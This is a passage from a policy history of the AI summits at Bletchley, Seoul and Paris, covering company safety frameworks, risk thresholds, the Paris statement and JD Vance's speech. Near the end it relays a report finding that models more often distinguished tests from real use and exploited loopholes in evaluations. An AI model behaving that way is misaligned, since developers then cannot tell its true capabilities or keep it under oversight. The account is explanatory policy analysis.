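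*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a possible equivalent for AI, under which a system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Suppose the chance of a billion-dollar attack next year is 2 per cent without the new model, and the threshold allows an increase of one percentage point. A model that raised the chance to 2.5 per cent would be acceptable, but if it raised the chance to 5 per cent, its developer would have to add safeguards, such as refusing requests for help with hacking, that brought the figure down to 3 per cent or less.

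The arithmetic is easy, but nobody has a reliable way to arrive at the 2 or the 5. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of flights, but frontier models are new, with few past incidents to count and so many uses that it is hard to list everything that might go wrong. Some participants at an OECD discussion replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to talk about thresholds.

Developers therefore mostly use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. One of Anthropic's, reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is the ability to give people with only a basic scientific education significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company compares what such people, given money and up to a year, could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources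 of 2023. It can test this at least roughly. A higher threshold covers models that would substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, a danger the ministers in Seoul had left out.

Schuett and colleagues define a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards surround it. Usage varies, but the Seoul ministers did not plan any red lines in this sense, because they were looking for the point at which a risk would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". A model beyond that point could still go on sale with the right safeguards.

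### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia joined later.

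Each company undertook to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company has to explain how it will assess its models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and describe what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

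That last promise is the strongest statement from either summit. A pause was only a suggestion in the Bletchley roundtable notes, but in Seoul 16 companies agreed to a conditional one that covered development as well as release.

However, the companies would choose the thresholds themselves, judge whether a model had reached them and decide whether their safeguards were good enough. The UK government said in a press release that developers would take input on the thresholds from governments and AI safety institutes, but the companies' text qualifies this with "as appropriate". The companies could also withhold commercially sensitive details and change their approach later if they gave public reasons. Sunak had said that companies should not mark their own homework, but under these terms they mostly would.

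The idea was not new to the leading developers either. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before they came to Seoul. For these three the commitments mostly confirmed existing policy, but the summit could add pressure on other developers.

### What the companies had published by the Paris summit

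The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. In March METR counted twelve published frameworks among the 20 signatories, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Ten of these were among the original 16 companies, and xAI's document was still a draft. IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices and that Samsung's framework concerned on-device AI. 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu and Mistral, the best-known AI developer in the summit's host country, had published none.

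The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, applied a stricter test by checking whether each of the original 16 companies had kept all its promises. It found that ten had not, including Meta and xAI, which METR counted as having published. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The group found the risk thresholds vague in every framework, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

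All the signatories had promised to set thresholds, but METR compared the twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds in only nine. Eight of the twelve set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and seven set conditions for halting its development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI had no conditions for halting development, although each had agreed to the sentence about not developing a model at all.

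Some conditions were also easy to escape. Meta promised security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a later assessment of twelve frameworks, concluded that the commitments were often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

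Still, the frameworks were probably Seoul's main achievement. Before the summit three leading developers had one, and nine months later most of the large American companies and a few elsewhere did too. The frameworks also continued to address catastrophic risk after governments had stopped using the word. Meta, for instance, based its thresholds on whether a model would uniquely enable an attack that could have a "catastrophic outcome". It is hard to know how many companies would have written a framework without the summit.

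The Seoul commitments may have influenced Chinese companies by another route. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed domestic AI safety commitments in December 2024, in language similar to the Seoul text. They promised to test their models for severe threats and to be open about the models' capabilities and limits. But none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

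The pressure seems to have faded once the deadline passed. METR still counted twelve frameworks in December 2025. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The companies had no formal occasion in Paris to account for what they had done. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, criticises the summit programme for including no follow-up on the frameworks due that week.

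### What became of the governments' thresholds

The companies at least produced documents that outsiders could grade. Among governments, the closest thing to a follow-up came from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It opened a public consultation on thresholds on 26 July 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert. That autumn, the OECD and researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, invited 379 experts to take part in a survey, and 166 did.

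The respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them and that governments should be able to enforce them. They also warned that a company might underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay under its limit. They were divided on how to justify a particular threshold and on what a company should do after crossing one, beyond telling the public and others concerned. Schuett and colleagues never asked directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their survey may have given the impression that thresholds were.

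Doubts about this came up in November 2024, when the researchers presented their first results to an OECD expert group. According to the OECD (2025), participants said that a threshold makes sense where danger rises substantially above a certain value, as with a car's speed, but may not suit other cases. Some experts also pointed out that the size of a risk is an empirical question, while how much risk a society should tolerate is a value judgement. More research would help measure the risk, but ministers were best placed to make the value judgement, and a survey of experts could not replace it.

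On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, the OECD and the British AI safety institute held a two-hour session on thresholds at a research campus outside Paris. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, mentions the ambition that the 27 countries and the EU had agreed in Seoul. The speakers came from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office, the OECD's nuclear agency and several research bodies. The OECD's account of the discussion ends with open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, and mentions no proposal from any government.

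No public record can be found of the threshold proposals that ministers had said they hoped to develop, either before the Paris summit or at it. Governments may have exchanged drafts privately, since proposals "for consideration" did not have to be published, but there is no record of that either. Paris was supposed to build on the Seoul promises, but according to *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, it "ignored them entirely". Schuett and colleagues published the full survey in August 2025, six months after the deadline, and wrote that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

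## What did the Paris summit put in the place of catastrophic risk?

The third summit took place at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron named it the AI Action Summit, and according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" meant adopting AI.

Macron still presented the meeting as a continuation of the first two. In the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the first of his four priorities was "trusted" AI, "following on from the Bletchley Park and Seoul Summits". The concerns he mentioned there were the reliability of information, the protection of rights and unequal access to the technology. His special envoy, Anne Bouverot, wrote that she wanted to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". She may only have meant that visitors should see working applications, but "science fiction" was also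 a common way to dismiss the fears of 2023.

### A larger summit with a wider brief

Five working groups, with more than 700 participants, prepared the summit from mid-2024. They covered public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. India co-chaired the summit, joined all five groups and co-led the governance group. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that their governance group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations for seven months of work.

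Catastrophic risk fitted best in the group on trust. The French government expected that group to cover cybersecurity, "serious risks" from malicious use, manipulated information, ethics and discrimination. Its plans for the group do not mention systems that escape human control, one of the two subjects Britain had chosen to focus on at Bletchley. The French government also said the summit would be a chance to "take stock" of the safety commitments that leading companies had already made. According to CSIS, none of the companies presented its safety framework there, and they used the event to show off new products. The official programme did include a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts were to rehearse crises involving AI systems.

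Britain had limited its guest list to about 100 people. France brought in more than 1,000, from over 100 countries, and added a science conference, a weekend of cultural events open to the public and a business day. The French government justified this by noting that only seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none. Opening up the summit was a fair response to the campaigners who had called Bletchley a "closed door event". It also made a different agenda likely, whatever the hosts thought about catastrophe, because a country without an AI industry may care more about access to the technology than about the dangers of the most advanced models.

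### The €109 billion

On the eve of the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI over the next few years. Daily Sabah's *Macron unveils ambitious $112 billion AI investment plan for France* quotes him as calling it "exactly the equivalent for France" of Stargate, the $500 billion American project that President Trump had promoted. Macron said it was "the same ratio" without explaining what he was comparing. The two investments are roughly proportional to population, since the United States has about five times as many people as France.

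Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros* describes the money as private-sector investment, although it included financing from the United Arab Emirates, and part of it consisted of stated intentions. The Emirati share was the largest. According to Fortune (2025), it was worth €30–50 billion and would pay for a campus built around a data centre of up to one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, intended to spend €20 billion, mostly on another data centre, and Euronext reports that it later planned to raise the figure to €30 billion.

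The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, also announced funding at the summit. A group of more than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion for European AI, and the Commission would add €50 billion.

Building data centres on this scale was hard to reconcile with France's wish for more "frugal" AI. The press kit described the AI sector's energy use as "untenable" and cited a forecast that the sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. Macron answered that French electricity is mostly nuclear. He told the summit that in France "we just 'plug baby, plug!'", a play on Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill".

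In the same speech he described a European model of AI that protects intellectual property, creativity and children. Laura Caroli of CSIS noticed that he had chosen these over fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, the basis of the European Union's approach since 2020.

### Six priorities and a paragraph on safety

The summit closed with the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The signatories affirmed six priorities:

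- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- innovation without excessive market concentration;
- good effects on jobs and growth;
- sustainability "for people and the planet";
- better-coordinated international governance.

The public-interest AI platform was the most concrete result. Its nine founding members were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. They wanted it to bring together public and private projects and support them with data, open models, computing power, training and money. For example, the platform could help researchers build a shared dataset in a language that commercial developers neglect, and a health ministry could then use that dataset to make a chatbot for patients. France worried that otherwise a few companies would control the technology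 and most countries could only rent it.

The signatories noted that they had discussed energy "at a Summit for the first time" and welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency. According to Climate Action, the agency's head announced that the observatory would open on 10 April and collect data on AI's electricity needs worldwide. Separately from the statement, France launched a coalition for sustainable AI with the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union, according to UNEP. The signatories also agreed that a network of observatories was needed to study how AI changes work and training.

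These are mostly plans to gather information. The French government had hoped for commitments to use low-carbon energy and for new environmental standards, but the final text contains neither and sets no budgets or targets. The summit asked little more of its signatories than the Bletchley summit had in its declaration.

The paragraph on safety has three sentences. In the first, the signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". In the second, they "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic language, noting something means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The third sentence is the only one about the future, and in it the signatories promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue working on transparency.

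That is the only time the word "risk" appears in the statement, compared with nearly twenty times in the Bletchley Declaration. The word "harm" does not appear in the Paris statement. Bletchley had listed disinformation after cybersecurity and biotechnology, and of the three, Paris kept only disinformation. At Bletchley, governments had called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks of frontier AI, but in Paris they stressed the "need and urgency to narrow the inequalities" between countries and to help poorer ones develop their own AI.

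The safety paragraph already had its final wording in the draft that the Council of the EU (2025) circulated to European governments on 7 February, three days before the summit, so last-minute bargaining did not weaken it. The main later change was to a sentence on governance. In the draft, the signatories had "worked towards a mapping" of existing efforts, but in the final version they merely took note of them. The draft does not show who shaped the safety paragraph earlier, or whether a stronger version ever existed.

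Reports differ on how many countries signed. On 11 February, the Élysée published an English list of 73 names that included Estonia twice, left out Cambodia and mixed governments with organisations such as the OECD and the company Hugging Face. The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same names. On 13 February, Climate Action reported 61 countries and the same two regional bodies. All 27 members of the European Union signed, making up nearly half of the countries.

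### The three texts compared

For Seoul, the ministers' statement is the one to compare, since it was more detailed on danger than the leaders' declaration.

| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Paris statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest word for harm | "catastrophic" | "severe" | None; only "risks" to information integrity |
| Frontier AI | Defined, with an agenda for its risks | Central to the section on safety | Not mentioned |
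| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control" | Systems that "evade human oversight" | Not mentioned |
| Weapons | Not mentioned, but concern about biotechnology and cybersecurity | Chemical and biological weapons | Not mentioned |
| Risk thresholds | Not mentioned | Planned, with proposals due before Paris | Not mentioned |
| Next task | Build shared evidence and national policies on frontier risks; meet again in 2024 | Identify thresholds and define dangerous capabilities | Build the AI platform and the job observatories; start a UN dialogue and scientific panel |
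| United States | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |

The first text is the only one that the United States, the United Kingdom and China all signed. China did not sign the most specific text. It signed again in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, and the specific dangers were no longer in the text.

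The blanks in the Paris column do not amount to a denial, because the signatories did not withdraw anything they had agreed earlier, including the reference to "catastrophic" harm that some had signed in 2023. A footnote limits the Paris statement to civil uses of AI, but it describes this as the approach of the previous summits, and in Seoul that approach had not stopped ministers from discussing terrorists with chemical weapons.

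The row on next tasks is more informative than the row on vocabulary, because summit statements are mainly useful for deciding what officials will work on until the next meeting. Officials were supposed to study the dangers of frontier AI after Bletchley and decide how much danger was too much after Seoul. The Paris signatories gave them no further work on either question and did not renew the lapsed deadline for threshold proposals.

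### The scientific report that the statement left out

At Bletchley, all the countries present backed a scientific report on advanced AI, and in Seoul ministers said they looked forward to reading the final version before the Paris summit. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) appeared on time in January 2025. Bengio led 96 experts in reviewing the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and what might help. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of the report's advisory panel, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The report does not recommend policies.

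The experts described new experiments in which an AI system sometimes planned the production of a biological weapon better than human experts with internet access. One leading company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". But even with a good plan, an attacker would still need substantial resources and expertise. The experts also warned that much of the relevant research is classified, which makes a full assessment difficult.

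AI systems could complete cybersecurity tasks of low and medium difficulty. One had found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software with human help. The experts could not tell whether these abilities would favour attackers, who can exploit such flaws, or defenders, who can repair them first.

The experts broadly agreed that the models of 2024 could not cause a loss of control, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but believed that the possible damage justified attention.

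Bengio and his colleagues called the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may choose measures that turn out to be useless, but if it waits for firm evidence, a sudden advance may leave it no time to prepare. The report's own evidence began to age before it was published. The experts finished writing on 5 December 2024, and Bengio then had to add a note about o3, a new OpenAI model that had passed an abstract-reasoning test he had until recently thought out of reach.

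France had publicly welcomed all this. Its AI minister, Clara Chappaz, and the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote in a joint foreword that the report "lays the foundation for important discussions" in Paris and that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". Yet the Paris statement did not mention the report. It referred instead to a planned United Nations scientific panel, perhaps because governments that wanted the United Nations to lead saw no reason to promote a report with a partly British secretariat.

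The press kit suggests another reason. In it, the French government credited Bletchley with starting work on "a solid scientific consensus" and argued that it was time for technical solutions and common standards. But the scientists had not reached the agreement that would have made this a sensible next step. They were divided over how soon the worst risks might appear, and they listed "sensible risk thresholds" among the questions that needed more research.

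Still, the Paris agenda had more in common with the report than the summit's critics acknowledged. Bengio and his colleagues had discussed six risks from the widespread use of AI: job losses, a global divide in research, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. The Paris statement touches on all of these except privacy, and it also covers the manipulation of public opinion, which the report had classed as malicious use. Governments can address the risks it covers through ordinary economic and social policy. The statement leaves out the risks that might kill large numbers of people: AI-assisted hacking, biological and chemical attacks, and loss of control.

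The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), was published in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It moved in the opposite direction to the Paris summit by narrowing its subject to risks at the frontier of AI. It no longer covered bias, the environment, privacy or copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the new United Nations panel.

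Bengio and colleagues found that the evidence for several of the risks missing from the Paris statement had grown. During 2025, multiple companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In one competition, an AI agent had found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyber-attacks. They judged that the AI systems of late 2025 still lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

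Testing had also become less reliable, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves differently during testing, its developer may release it without discovering what it can do. This weakens the companies' safety frameworks in particular, because a capability threshold is only useful if the developer can tell when a model has crossed it.

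The second edition came out after the Paris summit, and much of its evidence did not exist when the signatories met. But they had the first edition, which already described advances in the same areas. The United States nominated a Commerce Department official to the first panel but did not support the second edition. China nominated a member to both panels.

### How people reacted

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" on the day it ended. Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls the AI Action Summit a ‘missed opportunity’* quotes him thanking the French government but asking for "greater focus and urgency". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he said both were needed on democracies' lead in AI, the technology's risks, and the coming economic transition.

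Only the second of these is about safety. The summit had done something close to what he wanted on the third. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges*, Amodei wanted to monitor AI's effects on the economy, and the planned job observatories would do part of that monitoring. His main objection was about speed. Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns* reports his forecast that by 2026 or 2027 AI would match the collective intelligence of "a country of geniuses". Anyone who believed that forecast would find it strange to spend a summit planning observatories. Amodei had a commercial interest in persuading people that AI would soon be that powerful, but he was also asking for more attention to its dangers, which could bring his company more regulation.

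Bengio also thought the summit had missed an opportunity, though he acknowledged that important discussions had taken place there. Safety had lost its place on the official programme, but many people in Paris were still talking about it. Bengio spent much of the week at side events, some of which dealt with loss of control. Caroli wrote that industry and investors were at one summit while everybody else seemed to be at "an entirely separate, although very lively" one.

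The angriest response came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, he called the statement "actively worse than nothing" and described the event as "centrally coordination against AI Safety". The second charge is exaggerated if applied to the statement, which says that AI's benefits depend on safety and does not oppose any safety measure. The speech by the American vice-president, JD Vance, supports the charge better, because he told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

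Mowshowitz expected the companies' safety frameworks to be the summits' lasting legacy. He argued that voluntary promises like these can work only if there are few enough companies to hold responsible, the companies are willing to cooperate, outsiders can see what they are doing, and governments are ready to step in if a company breaks its word. He thought only the first condition was more or less met. The last two depend heavily on governments, so the promises became less credible when governments lost interest in them at Paris, even if no company changed its framework.

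He also quoted Stephen Casper, who helped write the International AI Safety Report. Casper asked people to imagine that the 2015 climate summit in Paris had been renamed the "Energy Action Summit", and that its hosts had invited fossil-fuel executives, raised money for fossil fuels, ignored the scientists' reports and produced an agreement that did not mention climate change. The comparison fits the treatment of the safety report well, but the state of the science was different. By 2015 climate scientists had long agreed that the planet was warming and why, while the experts on Casper's team could not agree on whether loss of control was likely or implausible.

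Others were relieved, including Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025) takes its title from a complaint by Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. MacCarthy argued that existential risk had always been a distraction. In his account, politicians in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse fears from science fiction but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted the vague phrase "AI safety". In his view, the phrase let them work on real dangers while appeasing the people who feared extinction.

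MacCarthy wanted government institutes to keep testing models for what he saw as real dangers, including chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-experts, large-scale disinformation and new kinds of cyber-attack. He did not oppose regulation, and he hoped that Paris would bring a "refocus on assessing and mitigating genuine AI risks". He also worried that algorithmic bias might lose attention along with extinction.

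The Paris statement does not contain this refocus. Of the three dangers on MacCarthy's list, it mentions only disinformation. It drops weapons and cyber-attacks, along with the loss of control that he considered far-fetched. His best evidence for a refocus came from the British government, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute after the summit and described its work in terms of weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. He was also wrong to say that Seoul had excluded almost every concern except safety, since the leaders there had put innovation and inclusivity alongside it.

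MacCarthy wished that the United States and the United Kingdom had signed in Paris, because their signatures could have "cemented the marginalization of speculative AI risks". The Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned about those risks since its 2023 open letter, had urged every country not to sign.

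## What did the United States reject in Paris?

JD Vance, the American vice-president, addressed the summit at the Grand Palais on 11 February 2025. He was on his first trip abroad in the post, and the speech was his first major policy address (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the*). Soon after he spoke, news came that the United States would not sign the summit statement.

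The United States' refusal to sign the statement seems to have had more to do with inclusion, the environment and international governance than with AI safety, which the statement covered in only three sentences. Vance dismissed AI safety as a theme in his speech, but he did not mention the statement, so the speech does not necessarily explain the refusal.

### The four points

According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes and began by announcing four points. The first was that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States would be the "partner of choice" for countries and businesses adopting it. He said the country had every part of the "AI stack", from chip design to finished applications, and would make sure that developers built the most powerful systems there with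 American-designed and American-made chips. Manufacturing them there was still an ambition, since Taiwan made most of the advanced chips that American companies designed.

Vance's second point was that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". His examples were European laws that are not mainly about AI. He complained that the Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, cost small firms so much that some blocked European users. heise's *AI summit in Paris* reported that he also attacked the EU's AI Act, but Vance never named the act. He also said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The Europeans in the room had reason to take this seriously because, as Adamson and Madhani noted, Vance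 had suggested that America might rethink its commitments to NATO if Europe cracked down on X, Elon Musk's social media platform.

Vance's third point was that AI must stay free of "ideological bias" and that nobody should turn American AI into a tool for censorship. He recalled image generators that showed George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. His fourth point was a "pro-worker growth path". He said AI would "never replace human beings", and that company leaders who talked about the fear that it would missed the point. He promised American workers higher wages and a "seat at the table" in all major federal policy decisions on AI.

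Miles Brundage, in *Emergency blog post*, found several of these themes roughly what people had expected. Some also fitted the summit well. The signatories of the Paris statement wanted AI to benefit jobs and growth and wanted to avoid excessive market concentration, while Vance warned against letting "massive players" dominate. CSIS observed that his government clearly agreed with President Macron's decision to talk less about risk and more about opportunity and investment. But Vance was selective about what he accepted from the hosts. He praised a remark about jobs by Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister and co-host, who had spoken just before him. He did not take up Modi's call, reported by Hallam (2025) in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, for "collective, global efforts" on governance that would address risks.

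### How Vance dealt with safety

Almost as soon as he started speaking, Vance said that his subject was not AI safety, the theme he remembered from the summit's title "a couple of years ago", but "AI opportunity". Later he said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

Neither remark is an argument that the dangers are small. At the time of Bletchley, Rishi Sunak had called the extreme outcomes unlikely and Kamala Harris had called the threats profound. Vance gave no estimate of the dangers and did not discuss engineered viruses, attacks on power grids or systems that escape human control. He used "risk" and its variants only when talking about conferences that are too "risk averse", firms risking fines under European privacy law, and the risks that innovators ought to take.

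He also said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those with "an incumbent advantage in the market". When a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

That is a reasonable question, because a company the size of Google can afford a department that tests models and files reports, while a start-up may not be able to. Campaigners with very different politics had made a similar complaint before Bletchley. But a company can profit from a warning that is also true, and scientists like Yoshua Bengio were not defending market share.

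The argument also fitted the companies of 2023 better than those of 2025. Adamson and Madhani quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling Sky News during the Paris summit that Europeans "don't have to regulate more". Vance himself was more sympathetic to incumbents when the regulator was foreign. He objected to the Digital Services Act, which puts its heaviest duties on the largest platforms, most of which are American.

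At the end of his speech, Vance returned to safety and compared AI to a sabre. The day before, his French hosts had let him hold the one that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, who fought for the Americans in their revolution. Vance said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". If leaders held back on AI because it might be dangerous, he said, they would change "the very future of the project" that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. He added that this did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

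Vance did not deny that AI could be dangerous. He did not say which concerns he would keep, though his comparison of AI to a sabre hints that misuse was among them. A sabre is dangerous because of the person holding it and never acts on its own, so the comparison fits misuse but not loss of control.

Some of his hostility may have been to what "safety" had come to mean. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a copy of a Financial Times report, says that senior figures around President Trump, including Musk, had attacked the previous administration's "woke" concerns over AI safety, such as bias and misinformation. Musk did not object to every kind of safety, since he had also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Harris had argued that AI safety should cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from bioweapons to biased algorithms. A politician who disliked the campaign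 against bias could therefore now reject "AI safety" as a whole, including its concern with bioweapons.

### The threat from foreign adversaries

About ten minutes into the speech, Vance turned to security. "Hostile foreign adversaries", he said, had "weaponized" AI software to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He added that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services, collect foreign data and spread propaganda. "This administration will block such efforts full stop," he said. He pledged that the United States would protect its AI and chips from theft and misuse, work with its allies to extend those protections, and "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people".

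He then warned other governments against buying from such regimes, citing the subsidized surveillance cameras and 5G equipment they sell cheaply abroad. Partnering with them, he said, "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that wants to seize its information infrastructure. He did not name China, but the reference was clear. The Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting yards away, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a Guardian report.

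Recent news about DeepSeek probably sharpened this part of the speech. In January the Chinese company had released a reasoning model free of charge, and Hallam notes that shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell by 17 per cent. Vance ended his warning with the Silicon Valley adage "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product". The adage fits a free chatbot better than a 5G mast, which the buyer pays for.

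In 2023, Sunak had talked about protecting humanity. In Paris, Vance talked about protecting America, its allies, and any country that might let a Chinese supplier into its networks. The stated source of the danger had also changed. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, attributed it to the models' capabilities, regardless of who built them. Vance attributed it to the models' owners, and he mainly suspected China.

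Most of the harms he described were espionage, censorship and propaganda, which are serious but do not kill people in large numbers. The "capabilities that threaten all of our people" come closest to catastrophic risk, but he did not say what they were. His language here was much firmer than anything in the summit texts, where governments promised to act "as appropriate", but he was promising to block a rival, which is easier than promising to slow down one's own companies.

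This part of the speech also had the most continuity with Biden's policy. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that the speech was "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration. That is right about safety and regulation, but Biden had tightened the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China two weeks before Bletchley, and they were in force when Harris spoke in London. Biden's government had treated China as a rival in building AI and a partner in discussing catastrophic risk, whereas Vance treated it only as a rival.

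### Why the United States did not sign

The American government gave no immediate reason for not signing the Paris statement. When reporters asked whether Britain was following the American lead, the British prime minister's spokesperson said Downing Street was "not aware of the US reasons or position". Most of what is known about the American objections comes from unnamed people and from reporters who do not describe their sources.

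An official from a country that signed, who was present for the talks, told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. According to heise, Politico reported that the obstacle was the wording on "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. A Times article, copied in Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, also says the Trump administration had opposed those words. CSIS lists all of these objections, qualified with "reportedly". The accounts are compatible, but the only one with a described source relies on an official from another government, which may have had its own interest in how people understood the American refusal.

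The rest is inference, though the statement provides good material for it. Its title included the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories also stress "the diversity of the AI ecosystem" and progress towards the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

Three weeks earlier, on his first day back in office, Trump had signed an order that began by attacking similar language. In Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), he claims that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" programmes have "corrupted" American institutions, and he blames "climate extremism" for inflation and for burdening businesses with regulation. The Paris signatories meant something different by inclusion, mainly access to AI for poorer countries, and by a diverse ecosystem they probably meant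 one with more developers. Even so, it would have been awkward for the vice-president to sign a statement with that title.

Outsiders anticipated the refusal. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January and asked whether the Trump administration would sign a text so focused on "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British AI Safety Institute, said that signing a similar final version would not be in the new administration's interests. The final version had the same title and much the same six priorities. The French hosts either did not expect the Americans to refuse over these words or decided that keeping them mattered more than getting an American signature.

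None of these reports mentions an American objection to the paragraph on safety or suggests that Washington wanted that paragraph strengthened. The United States could have signed the Paris statement without accepting any new duty concerning catastrophic risk. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the Trump administration thought frontier AI was.

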